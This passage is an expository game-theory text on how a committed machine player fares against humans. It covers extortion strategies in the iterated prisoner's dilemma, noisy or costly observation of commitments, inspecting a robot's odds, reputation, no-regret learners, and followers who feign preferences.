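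If the human always cooperates, the machine's behaviour depends only on its own last move. Let x be the share of rounds in which the machine cooperates. In the long run it must start cooperating as often as it stops, so 4x = 7(1 − x) and x = 7/11. Both players get 3 when the machine cooperates. When it defects, the human gets 0 and the machine gets 5. The human therefore averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and the machine averages 41/11, or about 3.73. Compared with mutual defection, the machine gains 2.73 and the human gains 0.91, exactly a third as much.

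| What the human does | Machine's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Tosses a fair coin each round | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

The machine gains three times as much as the human in every row, so any increase in the human's payoff gives the machine three times that increase. Press and Dyson show that both payoffs are highest when the human always cooperates. This is therefore the human's best response to extortion, though it earns the human less than the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

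A longer memory doesn't let the human avoid this relation. The proof by Hilbe and colleagues holds for any strategy the human uses, including one that depends on the last thousand rounds. In a game of limited length the relation is only approximate, but the same argument limits the error. The machine's chance of cooperating can't change by more than 1 between the beginning and the end, so with these probabilities the expected value of M − 1 over n rounds is within 26/n of three times the expected value of H − 1. The gap is at most 0.26 after 100 rounds and 0.026 after 1,000.

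### How far the machine can raise its demand

If the human cooperates fully, the machine gets (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and the human gets (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). When χ is 10, the machine gets about 4.13 and the human about 1.31. As χ grows, the machine's payoff approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, and the human's approaches 1. In that limit the human gains nothing by cooperating, so the machine has to use a finite χ.

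The same ceiling follows from Averboukh's principle, with whole strategies for the repeated game in place of single actions. The human can guarantee 1 per round by always defecting. The machine's best long-run average that still gives the human at least 1 is 13/3, reached when the human always cooperates and the machine cooperates in one round out of three. A machine could demand almost this much with a much cruder rule, cooperating in slightly more than a third of rounds as long as the human never defects, and defecting forever after the human's first defection. *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games* (Zuo and Tang, 2015) gives a linear program that finds the leader's best rule when the follower's strategy is also a program.

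Extortion with a factor of 3 is thus not the most profitable rule a machine could commit to, but its response is graduated. The crude rule ruins the rest of the game for both sides after a single slip, whereas extortion preserves the ratio whatever the human does and tends to reward each bit of extra cooperation.

Other choices of α, β and γ let the machine fix the human's long-run payoff. With probabilities of 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3, in the order of the table, that payoff is 2 no matter how the human plays. Press and Dyson show that a player can fix the other's payoff at any level from 1 to 3 in this way, but can't fix their own. Press found such rules by accident. He recalled in an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (2012), that his search program kept crashing because it assumed that a player's strategy always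 affects that player's own score.

The method does not work in every game. Hilbe and colleagues point out that the equations apply to any repeated game with two actions on each side, but that the solutions are often not valid probabilities. In the U-and-D game they never are. The machine's chance of playing U can only fall or stay the same after it has played U, and can only rise or stay the same after it has played D. The human gets 1 from both U with L and D with R, while the machine gets 2 and 3 respectively, so α can't be negative. The human gets 0 from both U with R and D with L, while the machine gets 4 and 1 respectively, so α can't be positive. With α at zero, the same conditions force β and γ to zero, which leaves no relation to enforce. A machine that replies within the round can take almost everything in this game, but one that replies a round later can't use four probabilities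 to enforce a relation between the payoffs.

### What extortion cannot do

Extortion fixes the ratio of the two gains but not their size. If the human always defects, both sides get 1 and neither gains anything, so the machine needs a human who will respond to the incentive to cooperate. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who starts from constant defection and repeatedly makes small changes that raise its own payoff. With an extortion factor of 5, every run ended with the opponent cooperating fully and getting 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94, though they had no proof that this always happens.

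An opponent with a fixed rule of its own may not give in to the machine's demand. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. This rule is an extortion strategy with a factor of 1, so it forces the two long-run payoffs to be equal. If the machine forces its own gain to be three times the human's, both conditions can hold only if both gains are zero. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes the result as a cycle of mutual defection.

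If two extortioners play each other and each insists on three times the other's gain, each gain must be nine times itself, so both gain nothing. Extortioners meet each other more often as they become more common. Hilbe and colleagues found in simulations of large populations that this limits how far extortion can spread among players who copy whatever succeeds. Shulman also reports a tournament, run by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, that included an extortion strategy with a factor of 2. It came second in matches won but second to last in total points. Constant defection won the most matches but scored the fewest points.

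The machine also has to keep to its extortionate rule after the rule has worked. Against a human who always cooperates, the rule gets the machine 3.73, but defecting every time would get it 5. Extortion therefore needs commitment for the same reason that choosing D did in the single game. Hilbe and colleagues make a similar point about two species whose members play against each other, such as a host and the microbes living inside it. The species that adapts more slowly can end up as the extortioner, because the faster one adjusts to it. In one of their simulations, the hosts took more than 90 per cent of the gains on average.

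The hardest opponent for the machine is a human who understands the rule and would rather accept a loss than an unfair share. If this human always defects, the human loses 0.91 per round and the machine loses 2.73. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Refusing makes sense as a way to get the machine to lower its factor, perhaps to 1. But if the machine's owner has "gone to lunch", as they put it, and left the program running, refusing won't change the factor and the human just loses the 0.91 per round. People do not always refuse. In the experiments behind *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion did best in long games against people who knew they faced a computer.

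## What if the human has to discover the machine's strategy?

In the examples so far, the human knew the machine's strategy exactly and at no cost. A real person may misread a program or have to pay an expert to examine it, and often knows only how it behaved last time. The machine's owner can then lose much of the gain from commitment, and sometimes the human loses too.

### A signal that is slightly wrong

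Suppose the machine in the U-and-D game picks an action it cannot change, but the human sees that action through an unreliable signal. Whichever action the machine picks, the signal shows the correct action 99 per cent of the time and the other action 1 per cent of the time. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise eliminates the leader's advantage.

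His argument concerns equilibria in which neither player randomises, so the human correctly expects one particular action. Suppose the human is certain of D. The human then treats a "U" reading as an error and plays R whatever the signal. But then the machine can switch to U without changing the human's answer, and it gets 4 instead of 3. So D cannot be part of such an equilibrium. U can, because a human who expects U plays L after either reading, and the machine then does best with U. The payoffs are 2 and 1, as in simultaneous play.

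Bagwell's own example is almost the same game as this one. The leader gets 2 more in every cell, and the follower loses one point for a wrong answer, as here. Turocy (2016) solves Bagwell's example by computer in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out randomness. Suppose the machine plays D 99 per cent of the time and U 1 per cent. A "U" reading is then as likely to come from a misread D as from a real U, so the human is indifferent between L and R after that reading and can randomise. Let the human play R after every "D" reading and after 49 per cent of "U" readings. The human then plays R about 99.5 per cent of the time if the machine picks D, and about 49.5 per cent of the time if it picks U. The machine gets 2 more from R than from L, so the extra 50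 percentage points gain it 1, the same amount it loses by picking D instead of U. Neither side can gain by changing strategy, and the machine averages 2.99.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) gives formulas for a game with the same incentives. If the signal is wrong with probability ε, the machine plays D with probability 1 − ε, and a human who sees "U" plays R with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

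| Signal is wrong | Machine plays D | Human plays R after "U" | Machine's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 2.99 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 2.88 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.50 | 0.75 |

The table stops at 25 per cent because Turocy finds that the equilibrium exists only when the signal is right at least three quarters of the time. With a less accurate signal, even a human who follows every reading does not reward D enough to make it worth playing.

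The machine therefore keeps most of its gain as long as the human pays attention to the signal, and the human has a reason to do so only because the machine sometimes plays U. Bagwell's equilibrium still exists, and so does a third, in which the machine rarely plays D and gets barely more than 2. Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria to argue for the one near the leader's outcome, and experienced players in Huck and Müller's laboratory experiment came close to it. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the reply to games with more players, where small noise leaves at least one of the noise-free outcomes nearly unchanged unless the payoffs involve special coincidences.

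### When looking costs something

A similar difficulty arises if the human can see the machine's action perfectly, but only after paying a small fee, say 0.02. A human who is sure the machine will play D has no reason to pay, and if the human won't look, the machine has no reason to play D. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including the textbook model in which one firm sets its output before another, a small fee returns equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if nobody could see the leader's action. In that analysis, commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational, for instance if they sometimes make mistakes but make the ones that lose more payoff less often.

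The machine does better in the U-and-D game. In one equilibrium it plays D 98 per cent of the time, while the human pays to look half the time and otherwise plays R without looking. Looking earns the human 0.98 (1 minus the fee), as does playing R without looking. The machine gets 3 from D, and U also averages 3 because it yields 2 if the human looks and 4 if not. The machine therefore earns as much as it would from a visible commitment to D, although this game also has the equilibrium with U, L and no looking. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, similarly finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment in contests where the second player decides how much to spend on a better signal.

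In these examples, a human who pays to inspect the machine sees the action itself. But if a program draws its random numbers from a source outsiders cannot predict, an inspection reveals only the odds of each action, and the owner can take advantage of that.

### Paying to inspect a robot

Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study a human who can pay to simulate a machine before dealing with it. Their main example is a loan. Bob's robot asks Alice for $100,000, which would produce a profit of $40,000. If Alice walks out, both get nothing. If she trusts the robot and it cooperates, they split the profit. If she trusts it and it defects, Bob keeps her money. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

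| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't inspect the robot, Bob never does worse by submitting one that defects, and he does much better if she trusts it, so she walks out. Suppose she can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot first. She can't do so every time in equilibrium. If she did, Bob would always submit a cooperative robot, so she would save the fee by trusting it without a simulation, and Bob would then be tempted to submit one that defects.

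If the simulation predicts the robot's actual move, Alice and Bob can each settle on a mix of strategies. With these payoffs, Bob submits a defecting robot 2 per cent of the time, while Alice simulates the robot four times in five and otherwise trusts it blindly. She averages $17,600 after the fee and Bob averages $20,000, so both are far better off than if she walks out.

But suppose the simulation shows only the robot's odds. Bob can then shave the probability of cooperation.

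| Robot cooperates | Alice's average from trusting, before the fee | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 2 | 32 |
| 83.3% | 0 | 33.3 |

Alice will still trust the robot if she finds a 1 per cent risk of theft, so Bob gains by adding that risk. If the robot cooperates 85 per cent of the time, she only just recovers the $2,000 she paid to inspect it. Bob can go lower still, because she has already spent the fee by the time she sees the odds, and she will trust any robot that gives her a positive average payoff. Her average payoff falls to zero when the robot cooperates with probability 100/120, or about 83.3 per cent. Alice can foresee all this, so she doesn't spend $2,000 on an inspection that would lead her to a deal worth nothing. Without inspections, Bob has no reason to submit anything but a defecting robot, so Alice walks out, as she did when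 she couldn't inspect at all.

If Alice could see the odds for free, Bob could make about $33,000 with a robot that cooperates slightly more than 83.3 per cent of the time. A $2,000 fee costs him all of it. He might offer to pay the fee for her, but Kovařík and colleagues doubt that he could remove the cost completely, because Alice would still be tempted to analyse the robot carelessly and save herself the effort. (Ismail's human simply takes the machine's strategy as given, so the problem doesn't come up in his theorem.)

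The U-and-D game fails in the same way. If the human pays to see the machine's odds and breaks ties in the machine's favour, the owner lowers the probability of D to one half, where R is worth no more to the human than L. The human would then do just as well to play L without looking, and the owner's best program against that is U. The machine gets 2 when the human can pay to see only its odds, down from 3 when the human could pay to see its action.

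### Trusting a little

Inspecting the odds can still help if Alice has a better fallback than walking out. Kovařík and colleagues let her trust the robot partially, for example by secretly registering her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. Partial trust gives each side 10 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot cannot tell whether Alice has trusted it fully or partially.

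| Robot cooperates | Alice, full trust | Alice, partial trust | Bob, full trust | Bob, partial trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 88.2% | 5.9 | 5.9 | 29.4 | 11.8 |
| 83.3% | 0 | 4.2 | 33.3 | 12.5 |

Bob now has to stop lowering the odds at 75/85, or about 88.2 per cent. Below that, once Alice has seen the odds, she prefers partial trust, and Bob's average drops from over 29 to about 12. At that limit, the deal is still worth $5,900 to Alice, more than the fee.

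In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits the 88.2 per cent robot but sometimes submits one that always defects. Alice sometimes inspects the robot, then trusts fully or walks out depending on what she finds. Otherwise, she trusts partially without inspecting. Skipping the inspection saves her $2,000 but costs her $25,000 if the robot is the defecting one, so she is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when Bob submits that robot 8 per cent of the time. She inspects about 31 per cent of the time. On average, Alice gets about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. If the inspection fee were smaller, Bob would submit the defecting robot proportionally less often.

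Alice's level of trust has to stay secret from the robot. If the robot could see that level, Bob could program the robot to defect after partial trust and to cooperate 83.3 per cent of the time after full trust, and the deal would again be worth nothing to Alice. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that when the machine sees the human's action before it acts, paying to learn its odds never creates an equilibrium better for both sides, provided the machine doesn't choose replies that are needlessly bad for both. The owner can use threats to hold the human to the security level, and a human who expects no more than that has no reason to pay for an inspection.

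Besides the partial trust case, the paper also finds benefits in games where the players must both agree on a project and trust each other. Sometimes it is even better if the human sees only the odds. Suppose Bob keeps his share of the profit in an account with a password that the robot generates at random. If Alice could predict the robot's random numbers, she could work out the password and take the money, so Bob would refuse to cooperate.

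There is probably no simple test for when inspection helps. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide, for games in general, whether the option to inspect a machine's odds creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game. It is also NP-hard to decide this for the human's payoff alone or the owner's alone. Even when a better equilibrium appears, the old ones remain. If Alice expects a robot that always defects, she learns nothing by paying to confirm it, so she walks out and Bob has no reason to submit a better robot.

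### Reputation

People may not need to inspect a machine that has already dealt with many others. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that a patient player facing a series of short-lived opponents can earn nearly as much without a binding commitment as with one, as long as the opponents think there is some chance that it is committed.

Suppose the machine plays the U-and-D game with a long line of people, each of whom plays once after seeing every earlier move. The machine's owner can change the program at any time, but each person starts out believing there is a 1 per cent chance that the program can only play D. A person answers L only if they think D is no more likely than U. If D then comes up, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability of the D-only program, because that program was certain to play D and the overall chance of D was at most a half. If the machine always plays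 D, the probability rises with each answer of L from 1 per cent to at least 2, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. After at most six such answers, it is above one half and everyone plays R.

An owner who keeps playing D thus gets 1 in at most six rounds and 3 in all the others. That averages at least 2.88 over 100 rounds and at least 2.988 over 1,000. The owner can always choose to imitate the D-only program, so no equilibrium can give the owner less than these averages. Even if people initially thought the chance of a D-only program was one in a million, the limit would rise only from six rounds to nineteen.

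The opponents have to be short-lived, or at least short-sighted, because the proof assumes that each responds only to what they expect the machine to do now. A person who expected to meet the machine again might play L to influence its later behaviour. The owner can also exploit the machine's reputation by playing U against someone who expects D. This earns 4 but proves to all later opponents that the program was not the D-only one.

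A machine's best commitment was not D, however, but D slightly more than half the time, and odds are much harder to learn from experience than a constant action. Karabag, Smith and colleagues, in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, model a leader with fixed odds and a follower who responds to the frequencies seen so far, as a pedestrian might respond to how often a self-driving car has stopped. Suppose the human plays R if the machine has played D in more than half of the earlier rounds, and L otherwise. The machine's expected payoff in the next round is then:

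| Probability of D | After 9 rounds | After 101 rounds | If the human knows the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 2.50 | 2.52 | 3.50 |
| 60% | 2.87 | 3.36 | 3.40 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The odds that work best against a fully informed human do worst of the three when the human has to learn them. If the machine plays D with a probability of 50.1 per cent, there is almost a 50 per cent chance that it will have played U more often than D even after 101 rounds, and the human then plays L. Karabag and colleagues prove, for several kinds of follower, that the leader's loss from being hard to read shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Halving the loss may therefore take four times as many rounds. If the leader always takes the same action, the loss vanishes after the first round. They recommend that a leader give up some of its theoretical payoff to be less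 random, at least early on.

### Learning by regret

A human can also learn which actions pay without ever estimating what the machine will do. Computer scientists study such learners by their regret, which is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over the whole game and what the learner actually earned. Write a_t and b_t for the actions of the machine and the human in round t, and h for the human's payoff. Then

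regret = max over b of Σₜ [h(a_t, b) − h(a_t, b_t)].

A no-regret rule is a way of choosing actions that makes the expected regret per round tend to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other player does. Such rules exist and are fairly simple. The learner tries every action at first and gradually favours those that have earned the most.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove that a strategic player facing a no-regret learner can get an average payoff as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value, the payoff from its best unconditional commitment. It does this by choosing its actions with the same odds in every round. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that others always match or beat. A machine playing this way doesn't have to announce the odds or prove that it will keep to them.

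In the U-and-D game, suppose the machine plays D 60 per cent of the time. The human then loses 0.2 on average each time they play L. If their total regret after 10,000 rounds is 100, which is typical of good learning rules, they have played L at most about 500 times. If the machine plays D 51 per cent of the time, the human loses only 0.02 per L, and the same regret allows about 5,000 of them. To get almost the full 3.5, the machine therefore needs a very long game.

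The human's average falls towards 0.5 in the process. Learning from experience leaves the human about as well off as if the machine had published its odds and they had best-responded.

### How a learner can lose more than a follower

Some no-regret rules give the machine more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues show this with a game in which the human has three actions. In the version below, 0.02 stands in for a very small number.

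| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The machine would benefit from playing Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the human's best response is Middle, and the machine loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0, whatever the human plays. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

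Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the human always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. The machine plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. The totals below show what the human would have earned by playing each action from the first round.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Human plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 510 | 0 | −490 | 0 | Right |
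| 1,000 | −490 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

For about 490 rounds, the human plays Right against Bottom and the machine earns 2 each time, so over the whole game the machine averages about 0.98 per round instead of 0. Middle would have earned the human 1 in each of those rounds, but the human avoids it because playing it throughout the first half would have lost 500 points.

The human's regret is nevertheless zero. They earned 0 in total, and no single action would have earned more over the whole game. Zero regret rules out only the complaint "I should have played Middle throughout". It leaves open the better complaint, "I should have played Middle whenever I played Right". Swap regret measures that one:

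swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [h(a_t, π(b_t)) − h(a_t, b_t)],

where π names a replacement for each of the human's actions. Here the human's swap regret is about 490.

The human in this example follows an idealised rule. Popular learning methods such as multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards actions with higher totals, add some randomness but are almost as easy to exploit over a long game. These methods are mean-based rules, and the machine's trick works against every rule in that class. Deng and colleagues describe the machine's problem as steering the human's running totals through a space with one dimension for each action, but they leave open how to compute the best route.

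A no-swap-regret rule, under which average swap regret tends to zero, prevents this kind of steering. The frequencies with which the machine played Top and Bottom in the rounds where the human played Right amount to a mixed strategy. If the human has no swap regret, Right must be close to a best response to that strategy. The Stackelberg value is the most the machine can get from any mixed strategy paired with a best response, so it can't have averaged noticeably more over those rounds. The same holds for the rounds with Left and with Middle. This cap applies even if the machine reacts to everything the human has done. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret rule into one with no swap regret.

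With only two actions, the human doesn't need the stronger rule, because replacing every L with R is the same as playing R throughout, which ordinary regret already covers. So in the U-and-D game, no machine can average noticeably more than 3.5 in the long run against a no-regret learner. Ordinary regret is also enough in zero-sum games.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any rule that does not keep swap regret low, there is some game in which a strategic opponent gets substantially more than the Stackelberg value. Against a rule that does keep swap regret low, the machine does best in the long run by repeating its Stackelberg strategy every round, according to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024).

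### What a no-regret human gives up

Regret is calculated with the machine's past moves held fixed, so a no-regret human ignores how their own choices change what the machine does next. The machine therefore can't influence them with threats or deals. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret human soon defects almost all the time, because defecting always earns more within a single round. An extortionate machine then gains nothing, but the human also misses the extra payoff from giving in. Collina and colleagues use the same game to show that a leader who commits to a whole algorithm can do better than one who repeats its best single-round commitment, but only if the follower best-responds to the algorithm.

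Two no-swap-regret players may also have reason to stop learning. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) points out that either player can secure its own Stackelberg value by abandoning no-swap-regret learning while the other continues it. Both have reason to keep learning only if each already gets close to its own Stackelberg value. In the U-and-D game, two learners would end up at U with L, because U is always better for the machine. The machine would get 2, so its owner would gain by replacing the learning program with one that plays fixed odds.

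A machine that faces several learners at once has a weaker guarantee. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader gets less than its Stackelberg value. That value assumes the followers play a Nash equilibrium among themselves in response to the leader, but no-regret learners can settle into a correlated pattern of play that is worse for the leader.

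The human's protection also has limits. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes no-swap-regret learners as "not manipulable", because the leader's average payoff eventually falls to the Stackelberg value, but warns that this can happen very slowly. The guarantee covers only games with known payoffs and a single simultaneous move per round. If a player has private information or a round has several sequential moves, low swap regret is not enough to hold the machine to its Stackelberg value, and the human needs a stricter learning rule.

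## How does doubt about the human's response weaken a commitment?

The machine can also be the one in the dark. In the U-and-D game, it gets 2 more when the human plays R than when the human plays L, whatever it does itself, and it gives up 1 whenever it plays D instead of U. If it plays D with probability q, its average payoff is

2 − q + 2 × (the probability that the human plays R).

By playing D half the time, the machine therefore gives up 0.5 compared with always playing U, and it comes out ahead only if this raises the probability of R by more than 0.25. If the human always best-responds, the probability rises from 0 to 1. If the human ignores the commitment, the probability doesn't change, even if the machine can predict that person perfectly. Against somebody who always plays R, for example, the machine should always play U and get 4. The machine also gains nothing if it expects the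 human to react but has no idea whether the reaction will make R more or less likely, because its estimate of the chance of R then stays the same.

Suppose the human best-responds with probability r and otherwise tosses a fair coin between L and R. R then comes up with probability (1 + r)/2 when it is the best response and (1 − r)/2 when it isn't. Committing to D slightly more than half the time gives the machine about 2.5 + r, and playing U gives it 3 − r, so the commitment pays only if r exceeds 1/4. (A plain commitment to D gives 2 + r, which beats U only if r exceeds 1/2.)

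| r | Machine's payoff from U | Machine's payoff from D just over half the time | Human's payoff when the machine picks the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

If the machine knows that r is just below 1/4, the human gets about 0.625, which is more than the 0.5 that a perfectly reliable human gets. Against a reliable human, it pays the machine to make L and R almost equally good for the human, so that even perfect play earns only 0.5. Against an erratic human, the machine does better by playing U, and the human gives the right answer, L, about five times in eight. The human gains because the machine expects errors, and would gain more by not making them. Someone whom the machine wrongly believes to be erratic can answer U with L every time and get 1.

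In Chicken, where each driver's payoff from a crash is −1,000, a much smaller doubt is enough to weaken the commitment. If the machine thinks the human has more than a one in a thousand chance of not swerving, it does better to go straight with a probability just above one in a thousand than to go straight every time. This probability is the smallest threat that still makes swerving the human's best response. The human's average payoff rises from −1 to about −0.001.

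### When errors hurt the human

Noise can hurt the human too. Suppose a machine guards one of two safes, with $3 in safe A and $1 in safe B, and a human picks one to rob. The human gets the money only if that safe is unguarded, and the machine loses whatever the human takes. If the machine guards A three quarters of the time, robbing either safe gets the human an average of $0.75, and the machine can't do better against a reliable robber.

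If the robber again best-responds with probability just under 1/4, the machine can guard A all the time, because the robber will often try A anyway. The robber robs B five times in eight and averages about $0.625. An equally erratic human also got 0.625 in the U-and-D game, but there that payoff was an improvement.

The safes game is different because it is zero-sum. The machine can always go back to guarding A three quarters of the time, which holds the robber to $0.75 whatever the robber does, so it will only switch to something that leaves the robber with less. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) note in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* that a follower who departs from the best response in a zero-sum game can only help a leader who plays its safest strategy. The machine has no comparable guarantee in the U-and-D game. It gets 3.5 if the human chooses R, but 1.5 if the human chooses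 L against the same odds.

### Not knowing what the human wants

So far, only the human's reliability has been uncertain. The human's payoffs may be uncertain too, even if the human always best-responds. Suppose some people value the outcome U with L at 9 instead of 1. L is then worth 9(1 − q) to them and R is worth q, so they choose R only if q, the probability of D, is above 0.9. The machine can't tell these cautious people from ordinary ones.

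If a share s of people are cautious, playing D just over half the time gives the machine about 3.5 − 2s, because cautious people answer L. Playing D just over 90 per cent of the time persuades everyone to play R and gives the machine about 3.1. The machine should therefore play D at the higher rate once more than one person in five is cautious. An ordinary human then gets 0.9 instead of 0.5, because the machine cannot persuade the cautious people with a lower rate.

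A leader that reasons this way plays a Bayesian Stackelberg game. It knows the possible follower types, the payoffs of each type, and how common each type is. The computation becomes much harder because the leader must consider every combination of responses by the different types. With eight actions and ten types, there are more than a billion combinations. Pita and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard in general, although the DOBSS solver handles it well enough that Los Angeles International Airport has used the solver to schedule security patrols.

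### Pretending to want something else

The machine may build its list of types by observing how a person responds to various commitments and inferring what that person wants. A human who knows this can fake different preferences. Suppose an ordinary human acts as though R were worth choosing only when the machine plays D with probability 0.9. The machine treats this as the human's real preference and plays D 90 per cent of the time. The human answers R, and the payoffs are 3.1 for the machine and 0.9 for the human.

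Feigning preferences lowers the human's payoff while the machine is still learning. A human who answers L when the probability of D is 0.7 gets 0.3 instead of 0.7. Once the machine has settled on a probability of 0.9, R is the best response under the human's real preferences, so the human no longer needs to pretend. Unlike open refusal, feigning works only if the machine mistakes the feigned preferences for real ones.

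Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower who can feign any payoffs can bring about exactly the outcomes that give the leader at least its security level. In the U-and-D game that level is 2, and D with R gives the machine 3. The human can therefore bring about D with R by acting as though R were attractive only when D is certain or almost certain. This gives the human 1, their highest payoff in the table.

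Part of the proof reverses the roles in Averboukh's argument about response rules, so that the follower answers every commitment except the target with whatever is worst for the leader. But there may be no set of payoffs that explains this behaviour, and a careful leader could notice. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can always construct a false payoff table that leads to the same outcome, and compute it quickly.

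Birmpas and colleagues make assumptions that favour the follower. The leader starts out knowing only its own payoffs and treats the follower's responses as truthful, while the follower knows both sides' payoffs. A leader that knew the follower's payoffs in advance would not be fooled. Only the final outcome counts, so the follower loses nothing by acting against its interests during the learning phase. The follower's false payoffs can also differ from its true ones by any amount, and the paper leaves open what happens when they must stay close.

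Still, a leader might be this gullible in some settings. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) mentions online shops that set personal prices from customers' past behaviour, and customers who change credit cards to spoil the profile. A shop that deals with huge numbers of people may not notice. The paper studies games in which the players move several times in turn. In these games, the leader's security level still limits how far the follower can deceive it if the leader commits to definite actions, but the conditions are stricter if it commits to choosing actions with set probabilities.

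### A menu for impostors

A leader who suspects deception can try to give the follower a reason to be honest. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a ranger can patrol one of two areas and a poacher raids one of them. There are two equally common types of poacher. Type A gains 3 from a successful raid on area 1 and 1/3 from one on area 2, while type B gains 1 from a successful raid on either. Both types lose 1 if caught. The ranger gains 1 by catching a poacher in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and loses 1 if a raid succeeds.

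If the ranger knew the poacher's type, it would patrol area 1 three quarters of the time against type A and half the time against type B, averaging a payoff of 0.5 against type A and 0 against type B. A type-A poacher who behaves honestly gets 0. If he behaves like type B instead, the ranger patrols area 1 only half the time, and he then raids it and averages 1. Every poacher therefore looks like type B, and the ranger averages 0 instead of the 0.25 it would average if poachers were honest.

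Gan and colleagues let the ranger commit to a menu that assigns a patrol to each type the poacher might claim to be. The best menu changes only the patrol for type B, shifting it very slightly towards area 1 so that a real type B prefers to raid area 2. A type-A poacher posing as type B would have to raid area 2 as well to maintain the pretence, and area 2 is worth so little to him that he would rather be honest. The ranger averages 0.2475, almost as much as if nobody could lie.

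This depends on the impostor always acting like the type he claims to be. If a type-A poacher could claim to be type B and then raid area 1 anyway, he would still average about 1. Such consistency seems a strong assumption for a poacher, although it may suit cases where the leader sees the follower's action and can punish inconsistency later. The model also assumes that both sides know a finite list of types and how common each one is. Even then, finding a menu close to the best one is NP-hard in general when the list is long.

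Deception doesn't have to hurt the leader. Gan and colleagues give a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. A leader who expects the follower to defect will defect as well. If the follower pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, the leader can safely commit to cooperating, and both end up with −1. Here too the follower has to actually cooperate, even though he could get 0 by defecting at the last moment.

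### Leaving a margin for error

Against a human whose mistakes have nothing to do with the stakes, like the coin-tosser above, the machine gains nothing by making R much better than L. Quantal response models assume instead that people make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the usual version, the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of λ times its payoff. The number λ measures precision: at zero the human picks at random, and as λ grows the human approaches a perfect best response. In the U-and-D game, the human plays R with probability

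1 / (1 + e^(−λ(2q − 1))),

where 2q − 1 is the amount by which R beats L. Putting this into the formula for the machine's payoff gives its best odds for each level of precision.

| λ | Machine's best probability of D | Human plays R | Machine's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 27% | 2.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 94% | 85% | 2.77 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 79% | 95% | 3.11 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 61% | 99% | 3.37 | 0.61 |
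| Perfect | just over 50% | 100% | 3.50 | 0.50 |

A moderately careless human gets the highest payoff here. Such a person reliably chooses R only when it is clearly better, so the machine has to play D with higher probability, which raises the human's payoff. With a very careless human, the machine would again lose more by playing D than it would gain from encouraging R, so it plays U.

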